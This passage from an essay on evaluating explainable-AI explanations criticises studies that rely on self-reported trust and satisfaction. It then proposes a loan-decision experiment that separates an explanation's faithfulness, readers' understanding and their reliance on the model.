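Several surveys suggest that user studies commonly rely on self-report, though the surveys do not give a single figure for how many do. Reinhard and colleagues found that only a small portion of the experiments they reviewed measured task performance or similar outcomes, and every measure of trust they list is subjective. The healthcare review lists 23 studies that measured performance and two that measured reliance. Many of the evaluations that Suh and colleagues read simply asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or to compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

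Self-ratings can seem to support each other. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts about an AI's decisions. The text raised perceived trust by 0.255, and a statistical analysis attributed 0.239 of this to a rise in perceived understanding. People may well have trusted the AI more because they felt they understood it, but a halo effect could produce the same result. Neither rating measures whether the text described the charts correctly.

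Some researchers also treat trust as a design goal. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of how systems present explanations, recommends designing them "to inspire trust". A trust scale is a reasonable way to check whether a design achieves this, but not whether the system deserves that trust.

### Three proposals for combining measures

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which lists "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" as separate principles. An explanation is meaningful if its intended audience can understand it, and accurate if it correctly reflects how the system produced the output. The bank's letter is meaningful but inaccurate. A satisfaction scale can contribute evidence only about whether an explanation is meaningful.

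Shymanski and colleagues note that DARPA's programme on explainable AI also used several measures, including explanation satisfaction and users' mental models. The programme published a literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included three of the four creators of the satisfaction scale. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues recommended evaluating how well the person and the machine perform together, not either one alone. To study mental models, they favoured asking people to predict the AI's decisions and interviewing them afterwards. They also accepted persuasion as a goal of explanation, but only when it results from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make.

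The Dagstuhl report comes closest to offering a practical procedure. Stumpf and colleagues argue that researchers should check an explanation's fidelity to the model before they study users. They recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding together, to see whether people are overconfident, and measuring trust separately from reliance. Their choice of measures also depends on the purpose. Users' satisfaction matters less when engineers are improving a model, and auditors need to assess fidelity and actual understanding but not reliance.

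Their list for auditors also includes self-reported trust, because they hold that an auditor should believe she trusts the system. This is an odd criterion, since an auditor who discovers discrimination ought to trust the system less. One of their examples, on fairness in hiring, also relies on showing people different displays and giving them a questionnaire, although it adds technical checks of the explanations.

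Their example from intensive care is much stronger. A nurse has one free bed and must choose which patient gets it. She chooses once before seeing an AI's ranking of the patients, with or without an explanation, and again after. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report her performance separately for its correct and incorrect rankings. She then fills out a questionnaire on trust, understanding and satisfaction.

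The design has no empty or false explanations, so it could not show whether a benefit came from true information about the AI. In the optional prediction test, the nurse sees an explanation of the same case she has to predict, which can give away the answer. If the explanation describes what would have to change for patient B to rank above patient A, she already knows that the AI put A first.

### A study that uses each measure

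A fuller version could use the loan example. The researcher trains two models, one that bases decisions on income and one that bases them on postcode, and writes letters giving each reason. Each letter is true of one model and false of the other, so if the researcher averages over both models, true and false letters contain the same reasons equally often. This solves a problem with many earlier experiments, in which the faithful explanation may also have been the more sensible one.

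The study would run in this order:

1. Test the letters on the models. The researcher changes one field at a time to a realistic alternative and checks that the stated reason affects the decision when it should. Because measures of faithfulness can disagree, she uses more than one.
2. Prepare the controls. Some participants get a placebic letter ("Your application did not meet our criteria"), and some see only the decisions.
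3. Run the prediction test. Participants read 16 past decisions on which the two models agree, with the letters for their group. They then predict decisions on new applicants without letters. Many of these applicants have an income and a postcode that point to different decisions.
4. Run the reliance test with other participants, because the prediction test could change how closely people read the letters. They judge old loans before and after seeing a model's recommendation and letter. The researcher includes enough wrong recommendations to measure both reliance ratios.
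5. Give everyone the questionnaire at the end, before they see their scores, so that they don't just rate how well they did.

Participants in the prediction test never see a decision on which the two models differ, so the researcher can use one set of answers for both. Suppose readers give the income letter an average satisfaction of 30 out of 40 and the postcode letter 24. Each letter is true of one model and false of the other, but its rating is the same for both, so true letters and false letters both average 27. The researcher also scores the predictions against each model in turn, which should distinguish the true letters from the false ones.

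In the reliance test, ratings could depend on faithfulness, because participants might see a revealing case such as the well-paid engineer's. If false letters got lower ratings in this test, that would show the scale can detect unfaithfulness under those conditions.

Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Changing the stated reason never changes the decision | The letter is unfaithful, however well it does later |
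| True and placebic letters get equal ratings | Ratings do not respond to the information in these letters |
| Only true letters improve predictions on conflicting cases | Readers have learned something correct about how the model decides |
| A letter passes the model test but does not improve predictions | The letter is faithful, but readers cannot apply it |
| People follow right and wrong advice more often, by the same amount | The letter increases reliance without improving judgement |
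| True and false letters improve both reliance ratios equally | The letter helps people decide, but not because it is faithful |
| True letters improve both ratios more than false or placebic ones | Knowing the model's real reason helps people catch its errors in this task |
| A true letter does well on the tests but gets low ratings | Readers find it unclear or dislike the reason, and separate items should show which |

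To conclude that two letters did equally well, the researcher would need an equivalence test, because a small study can easily miss a difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 175 people for each kind of letter in each test, or about 1,400 in all. Detecting a difference as small as Haag's average of 0.09 would require more than 1,900 people for each kind, whereas the healthcare studies averaged 34.5 participants.

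Few teams could run the full study for every explanation they build. A small team could still test the explanation on the model, which can catch false reasons, and then give its intended readers a short questionnaire, which can show whether they understand it. If both results are good, the team could report that the explanation is faithful by the measures it used and that readers find it clear, but it would have no evidence that the explanation improves anyone's decisions.
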